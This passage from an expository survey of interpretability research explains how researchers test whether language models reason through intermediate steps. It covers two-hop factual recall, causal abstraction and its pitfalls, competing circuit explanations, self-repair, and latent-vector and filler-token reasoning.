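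P(e₃) ≈ P(hop) × P(e₂ | e₁, r₁) × P(e₃ | e₂, r₂) + P(direct) × P(e₃ | direct) + other routes

P(hop) and P(direct) are the weights of the hop-by-hop and direct routes. A model can use both routes in one forward pass, so the weights are best read as each route's share of influence.

Suppose two models answer the Dallas question. In both, the hop-by-hop route finds Texas with probability 0.9 and gets from Texas to Austin with probability 0.9. The direct route gives Austin with probability 0.8, and all other routes together contribute 0.02. The models differ only in how they weight the routes. Model A gives the hop-by-hop route a weight of 0.4 and the direct route a weight of 0.5, and model B reverses these weights.

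Researchers then swap Texas for California. Assume that the swap affects only the hop-by-hop route, and that California leads to Sacramento as reliably as Texas leads to Austin:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Austin through Texas | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 |
| Austin directly | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.400 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.320 |
| Austin by other routes | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Total probability of Austin | 0.744 | 0.745 |
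| Share that comes through Texas | 44% | 54% |
| Sacramento after the swap | 0.324 | 0.405 |
| Austin after the swap | 0.420 | 0.340 |
| Top answer after the swap | Austin | Sacramento |

Texas contributes roughly half the answer in each model, and before the swap the two are practically indistinguishable. After the swap, a researcher who looks only at the top answer would wrongly conclude that model B reasons entirely through Texas and that model A doesn't use Texas at all. The Texas step in model B is real, and the swap works as predicted, but 46% of the original probability came from elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues' graph of the Dallas question has the same structure, with a direct path from Dallas to Austin beside the one through Texas.

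Liu and colleagues don't estimate the weights for real questions. They use the formula to justify a series of interventions that damage one place in the model and leave the rest of the forward pass alone. First they add random noise to the subject's vector and record the resulting activations. They then put one of these damaged activations into a normal run, at a chosen token and layer, and measure

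effect = P(right answer, normal run) − P(right answer, patched run)

In GPT-J, damage to the early layers at the end of the question did more harm than damage at the subject, and the harm increased with the number of hops. In the stronger Llama 3 8B, damage at the subject mattered much more. This suggests that weaker models rely more on direct recall, especially for questions with many hops. But the early layers at the end of a question also help the model understand what is being asked, so damage there affects more than direct recall.

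Biran and colleagues think back-patching works by giving the model another chance at the second hop, while Liu and colleagues suggest that it strengthens the early guess. The success rates fit either explanation.

### A fact the upper layers can't use

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about invented entities, so they knew exactly which facts had appeared together in training. They trained it on every fact individually and on two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts, so the other 5% never appeared in combination.

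The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact came from the 95%, even if the first fact didn't. Its accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact came from the 5%, although it recalled both facts perfectly.

The reason is that, for a single fact, the model's lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the intermediate answer and the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They can do this for facts that appeared in two-hop training, but not for facts the model learned only individually. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this division by blocking attention in layers 6 to 8, which reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero but hardly affected accuracy on single facts.

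This supports the "too late" explanation, in a model whose training data the researchers fully controlled. It would also explain why Balesni and colleagues' models could sometimes use a real second fact but not an invented one. The real fact may have appeared in many combinations during their original training, so that their upper layers could already use it.

The route also changed during training. Early on, the final answer became readable before the intermediate had clearly formed, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as memorisation. Later, the intermediate appeared at layer 5 and the answer followed. By then, the researchers could replace the intermediate's activation with one for the same entity from an unrelated fact, and the model usually still answered correctly. Accuracy on the two-hop training questions was close to perfect in both periods, so it did not reveal the change.

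They could largely repair the failures by making the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the upper layers could look up the same facts as the lower ones. Accuracy on questions with an unpractised second fact rose to between 54% and 97%, depending on the type of model, the data and whether the first fact was also unpractised. Some of these tests used real facts in ordinary language, but all the models were small, and large models trained on text from across the internet may divide the steps among their layers differently.

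### Heads that carry the intermediate across languages

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry the intermediate to the end of the question in two much larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They asked the same questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. One question asks for the capital of Stephen Harper's country of citizenship, where the intermediate is Canada. They kept only questions for which the model knew both facts and couldn't answer if either the subject (here, Harper) or the first relation (country of citizenship) was left out.

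A head that carries Canada should matter when the model has to work out Canada, but not when the question names it. Kim and colleagues therefore scored each head as

score = z(importance for first hop) + z(importance for both hops) − z(importance for second hop)

where z puts the three measures on a common scale. They took the heads with high scores in all five languages and kept those whose removal made the right answer less likely. This left 70 of Llama's 5,120 heads and 42 of Qwen's. They also found separate sets for individual languages other than English, with very little overlap between them.

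Removing the shared heads reduced the typical probability of the right answer by a factor of 2.3 to 8, depending on the model and language. The effect on the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, was 39 to 89 times that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

They also doubled the shared heads' output on questions that the model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected 37% to 52% of Llama's mistakes and 12% to 35% of Qwen's, compared with averages of about 10% and 5% for random heads. In the corrected cases, the model had the facts but used them too little. The same change also made about 10% of Llama's previously correct answers wrong, and about 13% of Qwen's.

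These results are good evidence that two-hop answers depend on a small set of heads, many of them common to several languages. The evidence that the heads carry the intermediate is weaker. For the shared heads, it comes from the scoring formula, which ranked heads largely by their importance for the two-hop question. For the language-specific heads, the researchers also used Patchscopes, but they applied it to the whole layer's activation and accepted a head if the intermediate appeared in a single trial. When they required at least three successes, no heads remained in Llama's Chinese and Spanish sets. A better test would be to replace what the heads carry for Canada with what they carry for Australia, and see whether the model answers "Canberra".

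Nor can the study reveal how often models use a direct route, since the researchers had removed the questions most likely to have one.

### Measuring each route's share

Someone checking whether a model reasoned through Texas should therefore measure how much of the answer came through Texas and how much came by other routes. The necessity score measures this poorly, because a shortcut that can produce the answer alone can hide the loss of the Texas route. The scores the model computes before softmax are a better measure.

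Suppose that Austin has only one rival, and that the Texas route and the direct route each add 3 to Austin's lead over it. The lead is then the log-odds, the logarithm of P(Austin) / P(rival):

| Routes left working | Austin's lead | Probability of Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 99.8% |
| Through Texas only | 3 | 95.3% |
| Direct only | 3 | 95.3% |
| Neither | 0 | 50.0% |

Removing the Texas route lowers the probability by only 4.5 percentage points if the direct route is working, but by 45.3 points if the direct route is blocked. The log-odds fall by 3 in both cases, which correctly attributes half the total effect to each route. In a real model the routes may interact, so the effect of removing one could depend on whether the other is working, even in log-odds. In that case, researchers should report the effect both with and without the other route.

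The direct route is harder to block because it has no intermediate step, like Texas, that researchers can look for, and both routes start from the word Dallas. Researchers could try to cut the connections from Dallas to Austin while leaving those from Dallas to Texas. Other parts of the model may also compensate for whatever they remove, so a small drop could mean either that the route was unimportant or that other parts replaced it.

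Researchers also need to report the shares for individual questions. An average of 50% could mean that a model gets half of every answer through the intermediate, or that it uses the intermediate for half the questions and not for the rest. Khandelwal and Pavlick's results look more like the second case. A researcher would learn little about a particular answer from the average.

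## Could a wrong account of the internals pass every test?

Researchers' account of a model's steps could be wrong even if every swap they try changes the answer as they predicted. The swaps may work for a reason unrelated to how the model normally reaches its answer, or several incompatible accounts may predict the same results. Researchers have found examples of both, mostly in small networks but also in language models.

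### When an algorithm counts as an explanation

Much of this debate uses a framework called causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out its general theory. An algorithm explains a network if each of its intermediate values matches some part of the network's activations, and changing the value in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes them, these swap in a representation that the network formed for a different input, so patching is one way to do it. The score is

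interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree / all swaps

Take the sum 2 + 3 + 4. One algorithm adds from left to right and another from right to left, and both always give the same total. To tell them apart, researchers can swap in an intermediate value from another sum, such as 6 + 1 + 5. The table also includes a made-up network that stores the three numbers in separate units and adds them all at once:

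| | No swap | Sum of the first two numbers swapped | Sum of the last two numbers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right algorithm | 5 + 4 = 9 | 7 + 4 = 11 | No such step |
| Right-to-left algorithm | 2 + 7 = 9 | No such step | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Network that adds all three at once | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 | 6 + 1 + 4 = 11 | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 |

The network gets a perfect score for both algorithms, although it never computes either intermediate sum. Patching a single direction instead of two whole units doesn't help. Patching the direction that raises the first two units equally adds 1 to each, and the network again answers 3 + 4 + 4 = 11.

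### A pathway that only the patch uses

Researchers often don't know which direction in the activations holds a value, so they use training to find it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until swapping the activations along it between inputs changes the output as the proposed algorithm predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that DAS can find a direction that passes this test even though the model doesn't normally use it.

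Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first follows the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. These are the results when the input is 1 and researchers patch in activations from a run where it was 5:

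| What the researchers patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction that raises the first two units equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the first two units add up to 1 in one run and 5 in the other, so the patch adds 2 to each. This activates the second unit, which is inactive in every normal run. Someone who saw only the outputs would think this direction carried the signal, as the third unit does.

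Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is Mary. They trained a direction for the order of the names in an MLP that, according to earlier research, contributes little to this task. They trained another in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's lead for the right name each patch removed, where more than 100% means that the wrong name came out ahead on average:

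| What the researchers patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction gets most of its effect from a part that does nothing by itself, while the residual-stream direction works almost as well without that part. The MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because they could find such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in the residual stream, since everything the model passes on at a token goes through it. Anthropic's J-lens swaps change the residual stream.

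### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They apply Makelov and colleagues' check to the third unit of the small network, which actually carries the signal. Part of this unit's direction also has no effect on the output, because a rise in the third unit can cancel a fall in the second. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejects the correct answer.

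This result depends on whether researchers stretch the remaining direction back to length 1. If they do, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, the patch gives the full 5, but the dormant pathway then passes the check too. With or without the stretching, the check can't separate the two directions in this network, possibly because the network has only one output. In GPT-2, the check did separate the MLP from the residual stream.

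Wu and colleagues also think the MLP result is too weak to count as a false discovery. The patch made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), their earlier study of the model Alpaca, found accuracies of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts nearly half of the lead by itself is still important.

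In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions that changed facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction came from a single pair of facts, so it would also fit a trivial algorithm that returns the other prompt's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others. However, both groups found that GPT-2 Small keeps the order of the names in the residual stream after the same layer, where swaps worked 70% to 75% of the time.

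### Tens of thousands of perfect explanations

Even a real part of the mechanism may not be the only candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network might compute it as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which are different algorithms with the same outputs. The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively.

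They found 85 circuits that gave the right output on their own. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations. On average, 536 sets of labels fitted each circuit perfectly, making about 45,500 explanations in total. When they started from the algorithms instead, they tested only two but also found many explanations, with 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network's neurons so that every swap had the predicted effect.

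As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of competing explanations based on circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer neurons free. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer competing explanations than their size suggests, but nobody can count them.

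Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two units, A and B, that both copy an input. The output is true if either unit is true. Either unit alone reproduces the output, so there are two smallest circuits, and each leaves out half the mechanism. Changing one unit at a time shows that both accounts are incomplete. If the input is true and researchers set A to false, the full network still outputs true because of B, but an account containing only A predicts false. An account containing only B makes the same error when the input is false and researchers set A to true.

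### Interchangeable neurons in two-hop questions

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for competing explanations in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-hop questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first hop alone, where the answer is Simba. The models then ranked the intermediate above the right answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

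With 12 neurons there are 4,096 possible subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. Often a few neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small lead for the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.)

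The neurons' effects roughly added up, so these subsets may be parts of a single mechanism rather than rival mechanisms, with each part large enough to change a close decision. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-hop question also did considerable damage, so part of the effect was general disruption.

For larger circuits, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well. They may still differ in what they compute. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that circuits obtained through different but defensible analysis choices are not functionally interchangeable.

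### Mappings that can fit anything

Causal abstraction also requires a mapping between the algorithm's values and the network's activations. DAS normally uses a rotation, which can only pick out directions. But a network might store a value in a more complicated way, so it seems reasonable to allow more complicated mappings.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there is no limit on the mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in order. The mapping can then recover the input from the activation, work out what the algorithm would answer after its intermediate values are swapped,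 and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The same problem arises when a probe learns to do the task itself.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained mappings for language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task with Mary and John. The algorithm they tested detects the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched the models on 100% of swaps, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

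Those mappings failed on names that hadn't appeared in training, because they had partly memorised the training names. Restricting the mappings to linear ones also helped. As the largest model learned the task, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope from a measure of what the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

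### A false carry in Llama

Even linear mappings can be wrong. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) reports a case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Adding 27 + 64 to get 91 involves carrying a 1, while adding 18 + 11 involves no carry. If the model uses a carry to compute 27 + 64, and researchers replace the carry's value with its value from 18 + 11, the model should answer 81.

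The researchers trained a mapping that made such swaps work, using a rotation and a small linear adjustment in two dimensions. Within those dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. The mapping had connected them, so a difference along the first produced a change along the second. When the researchers removed both dimensions, Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also connect the carry signal to changes other than 10, which no correct method of addition would need.

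Llama may well use a carry somewhere else, but this experiment didn't find one. A false Texas step could arise in the same way if training connected a direction that detects Texas to a separate one that makes "Austin" more likely. The France and Paris objection relied on the two representations overlapping, but a trained mapping can connect representations that don't overlap.

Anthropic's experiments are less vulnerable to this problem, because neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Lindsey and colleagues trained a direction to make a particular swap succeed. Lindsey and colleagues did choose layers and strengths by trial and error, but this gave them far less freedom than training a mapping would have.

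### When other components compensate

The small fall in Llama's accuracy is not conclusive, because a model can compensate for what is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer during factual recall increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar self-repair after removing single attention heads, in models of several families and sizes. The repair varied greatly between prompts and was usually incomplete, though it sometimes overcompensated.

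Some of the repair comes from the rescaling before the model's output. If removing a head makes the residual stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to small sets of neurons.

Suppose a head adds 3 to Austin's lead, and when researchers remove it, later heads add an extra 2. The lead falls by only 1, so the ablation understates the head's normal contribution by two thirds. This differs from having two working routes, because the later heads compensate only after the removal, so studying the intact model wouldn't reveal it.

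Researchers can prevent compensation by holding the later components at their normal values during the ablation, but this also blocks anything the head normally does through those components. They can also damage the whole run and restore one component at a time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that when either of two components is enough to produce the answer, restoring them one at a time finds both, while removing them one at a time finds neither. Removal is the better test when the answer needs every component in a chain.

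### Tests that a wrong account is more likely to fail

Testing on unfamiliar inputs exposed the mappings that had memorised names, but it doesn't expose every wrong account. Makelov and colleagues tested their misleading MLP direction on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns, and it still had its effect, because a dormant pathway can work on any input of the right kind.

A comparison with random neurons can also miss a mistake. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 chosen neurons to zero while a small Qwen model answered questions about capitals. The right answer's lead fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had practically no effect. But nothing happened when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions. Those values were almost the same for every question, so they couldn't have determined which capital the model named.

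Another safeguard is to check that small changes to the examples don't produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that they often do and proposes guarantees of stability, but a stable circuit could still be the wrong one.

A more demanding test is to fix the account first and then predict the results of a different kind of intervention. The false carry passed the swaps that the researchers had trained it to pass but failed when they tested it by removing it. The MLP direction in GPT-2 failed when Makelov and colleagues patched the whole MLP. By contrast, when Gurnee and colleagues swapped Spanish for French, the answers to several questions changed as predicted. A direction that merely favoured one of those answers would be unlikely to have this effect. Their ablations also supported the account, although they removed many directions at once rather than one particular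 intermediate.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may not matter if several explanations pass, as long as they let people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On this view, researchers should state which changes they care about and judge an account by its predictions for those. If two accounts disagree about a change that matters, researchers can make that change and see which is right.

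This standard is sensible for predicting what a model will do, but less satisfying for finding out whether the model took a particular step. The network that adds three numbers at once never computes the sum of the first two, yet an account that includes this sum correctly predicts the result of every swap of it.

A more precise intervention can sometimes show whether an account is correct. In that network, researchers could change the first number alone, which would be impossible at a layer that kept only the sum. But a transformer's residual stream can hold both the original numbers and their sum, so finding the numbers there wouldn't show that the model had skipped the step.

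## Can the steps still be checked when models reason in vectors or filler tokens?

When a latent reasoning model passes vectors between steps, or an ordinary model computes over filler tokens such as a row of dots, the output contains no steps to check. Researchers can still apply readouts and patching to the activations.

### Feeding vectors back into the model

Coconut and CODI, two common latent reasoning models, read their final activation back in without first converting it into a word. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the process as

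h(t) = F(x, e(1), …, e(t))

e(t + 1) = g(h(t))

where x is the question, F is the transformer, h(t) is its final-layer activation at the last position and e(t + 1) is the vector it reads in next. In Coconut, g leaves the vector unchanged. In CODI, g is a small trained network. After a fixed number of these latent vectors, usually six, the model writes its answer in words.

Coconut first learns to write out its reasoning steps, and training then replaces them with latent vectors one step at a time until no written steps remain. CODI learns written and latent reasoning at the same time, and is trained to have similar activations in both at the point of answering. Because both models learn from written solutions, their vectors may be easier to read.

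A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. Coconut's developers suggested that it uses such vectors to explore many paths through a problem in parallel.

### When the vectors make no difference

Before interpreting a latent vector, researchers should check that the model's answer depends on it. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, then stopped the latent reasoning early to see whether the answers changed.

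Two of the datasets, ProsQA and PrOntoQA, contain logic puzzles about invented categories. For example, if Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, then Tom is a zhorpus. On these puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent vectors as with six. Replacing each vector with its average over other puzzles changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On GSM8k-Aug, an expanded set of grade-school maths problems, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 6 to 32 points.

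A model can solve PrOntoQA puzzles without searching, because moving at each step to the category with the most onward links always leads to the answer.

Aswal and colleagues ran a similar test on versions of GPT-2 Small, using ProsQA and GSM8K. They included a model that followed Coconut's training schedule but read learned filler tokens instead of its own vectors, and a Coconut model whose training mixed the stages of the schedule. The table shows accuracy with and without the vectors or filler:

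| Model | Puzzles, with | Puzzles, without | Maths, with | Maths, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Learned filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The mixed-stage model did better at maths without its vectors, possibly because it had kept the ability to write out its steps.

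The large fall for Coconut may exaggerate how much the vectors help, because Coconut always has latent vectors by the end of its training and removing them puts it in an unfamiliar situation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe avoided this problem by training each model to answer immediately, after written steps or after latent vectors. The GPT-2 version of Coconut then scored 22.4% on the maths problems when it answered immediately and 22.1% with latent vectors. The vectors added about six points for CODI on GPT-2, but CODI on Llama did slightly worse with them.

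### Looking for the expected steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read the vectors only on the maths problems, where the vectors mattered. They applied the logit lens to each vector and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. A search program then worked backwards from the answer, checking whether each number in a known solution appeared before the result that depended on it.

One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crossword puzzles of 10 minutes each and 8 sudoku puzzles of 5 minutes each. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut's vectors, 30 ranked first at one position, 40 at a later position and 70 at the last position.

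When the program could take numbers from the question as well as from the vectors, it found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model. When every number had to appear in the vectors, the rate was still 65% for Coconut on GPT-2, but only 8% to 17% for the other three models. Their vectors mostly contained results, such as 30 and 40, and not the numbers used to calculate them.

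As a check, the researchers searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even with five unrelated solutions to choose from, the program found one in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lens wasn't showing so many numbers that any solution would match. Some of the failures also came from the search, which only looked for known solutions. In one problem, Coconut seemed to add 36, 46 and 40 in a single step, which was correct but not on the list.

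A correct solution also appeared in the vectors for 24% to 36% of wrong answers, usually alongside a wrong calculation that ranked higher. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she started with $60. Coconut's vectors contained the 40 it needed to subtract, but it answered 140, as if it had added 40 to 100.

Finding intermediate results in a model's vectors doesn't show that feeding those vectors back into the model produced them. In Aswal and colleagues' test, the model with learned filler tokens contained the expected intermediate results more often than CODI did, even though its vectors were never fed back. This is evidence against crediting the feedback, but the results could still be real steps that the model calculated within its layers and used.

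### Finding steps without a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method for problems whose solution the researcher doesn't know. For each vector, the method takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. It lists the sums, differences, products and quotients that would give this result, using numbers from the question and earlier vectors. It then changes a number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the result in the vector changes as each formula predicts.

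In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. One of the vectors contains 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10:

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Number in the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

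Only 22 − 5 fits every row. In the same way, the program finds 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390. It then works backward from the final answer to connect the steps into a solution and counts the solution as verified if every step passes enough of its three tests.

For Coconut on GPT-2, the program verified a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one test, 84% when it had to pass two and 67% when it had to pass all three. Requiring only one test is too lenient, since 5 + 22 − 10 would pass. Results for the other models were lower, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe the overall rate for correct answers as a majority in their abstract and nearly a majority in their discussion. The program verified solutions for a minority of wrong answers, so a missing solution could be a useful warning that an answer is wrong.

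The researchers could use only 460 of the 1,319 test questions, because the method requires every number in a question to be different and to fit in a single token. Each step also has to depend on a number in the question, so the method couldn't check a fact the model recalls from memory, such as which state Dallas is in.

These tests change the question, not the vector. They are good evidence that the vector contains 22 − 5, but the model might still get 390 without using that step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore don't claim that the model uses the steps they find.

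### Changing the value inside a vector

Dilgren and Wiegreffe build on an earlier study of CODI on Llama 3.2 1B that did change the vectors. It used maths problems with a fixed three-step structure. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The first intermediate value (8 in this example) was readable in the third latent vector, and the second (16) in the fifth.

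The researchers replaced one vector at a time with an average of vectors from other problems. Accuracy fell only when they replaced the third or fifth vector and the other problems had a different intermediate value from the original. Averaging removes most of what is particular to any one problem, so this test gives better evidence than copying a whole activation from a single prompt.

They also checked whether the model gave the answer that the new value implied. For example, if the fifth vector in the team problem held 20 instead of 16, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the implied answer much more often than after a random replacement, though it often gave a different one.

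One reason may be that the model also works directly from the question. When the researchers blurred the numbers in the question's activations, accuracy fell from about 55% to almost nothing, and restoring the latent vectors brought it back to only about 20%. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked as well as the originals, so the recovery depended on those values. The vectors therefore meet the third of the five claims in many cases, but they probably don't account for most of the effect.

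Aswal and colleagues compared the two kinds of task by copying activations from one question into a run on another. They measured how far this restored the first question's output:

recovery = 1 − (distance from original output after copying / distance before copying)

A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. On maths problems, copying all the latent vectors together gave the best recovery for Coconut and CODI, even though the rest of the prompt belonged to another question. On logic puzzles, copying the vectors gave no recovery.

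The puzzle vectors did have some influence, however. When the researchers took the directions in Coconut's vectors to which its answers were most sensitive and amplified them by up to 100 times, the answers changed more often than with random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a vector's influence is a matter of degree. But the ablation is better evidence of the vectors' normal influence, because such strong amplification shows only what influence they could have.

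### Vectors that lose their influence during training

A model's use of its vectors can also change as training continues. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested saved versions of Coconut and CODI throughout their training. They edited 405 ProsQA puzzles so that the other of the two offered answers became correct, and measured

responsiveness = P(new correct answer after the edit | correct answer before the edit)

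During two of the middle stages of Coconut's training on GPT-2, accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The model increasingly gave the original answer even when an edit had changed the correct one. Unfamiliar wording doesn't explain this, because late in training the model was right on 97% of puzzles after edits that left the answer unchanged, but on only 21% after edits that changed it. CODI hardly responded to the edits at any point.

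Jin and colleagues also replaced all the latent vectors with random noise. On ProsQA, this changed Coconut's answers less often as training went on. In the Llama version, it changed only 4.75% of answers at the first test, and the rate later fell to zero. But the vectors also lost influence on puzzles where the model kept following the edits, so this loss can't fully explain why the model became less responsive.

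Jin and colleagues trained one Coconut model on GSM8K problems with two answer options and another on the same problems without options. As training progressed, noise in the vectors came to matter less for the first model but more for the second, which had to calculate a number. A model may be able to choose between two options without doing the whole calculation, but the answer format may not be the only cause of the difference, because the models were trained separately and the wrong options could contain clues.

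On ProsQA, responsiveness fell after written steps were replaced with latent vectors. When the researchers delayed one replacement by six passes through the training data, the drop also came six passes later. They then trained each latent vector to predict the first token of the category reached by the written step it replaced. This raised responsiveness at the end of training from 10% to 30% without lowering accuracy. A model trained to write out its steps still responded to far more of the edits.

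The result of a test on one saved version of a model therefore may not apply to a later one. Researchers would have to repeat the test after further training, and separately for each kind of task.

### What a row of dots can hold

Filler tokens in a prompt, such as dots, provide extra positions but no extra depth, because the model processes them in the same forward pass as the question. A latent vector adds depth by carrying a result from the last layer back to the first.

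Brauer and colleagues, who found that filler improved the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, also examined the filler positions. Some questions asked for a sum, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, which suggests that the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

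The model used filler dots differently from a written chain of thought. On systems of equations, each written step appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers, in the same order as without filler, but spread over many token positions.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced only what the attention heads had stored for the dots in one question with what they had stored for the dots in another. For example, one question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and the other for a different fact plus 93. After the transplant, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On systems of equations, the transplant changed 35% of answers, but only 6% became the other question's answer. The dots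 therefore influence the result, but the model must also use information from elsewhere or store some of it in a form that doesn't transfer cleanly.

In questions that add two facts, the first number was readable mainly at 12 of the filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 had 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler positions, whereas transplanting the other 41 had little effect.

Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the model, subtracted the average result for other questions and added up the scores. They gave a second language model the 50 highest-scoring tokens, but not the question, and had it guess what the first model had been reasoning about. With the better of two judges, the guesses included the right values for 82% to 94% of the correctly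 answered questions, depending on the model and task.

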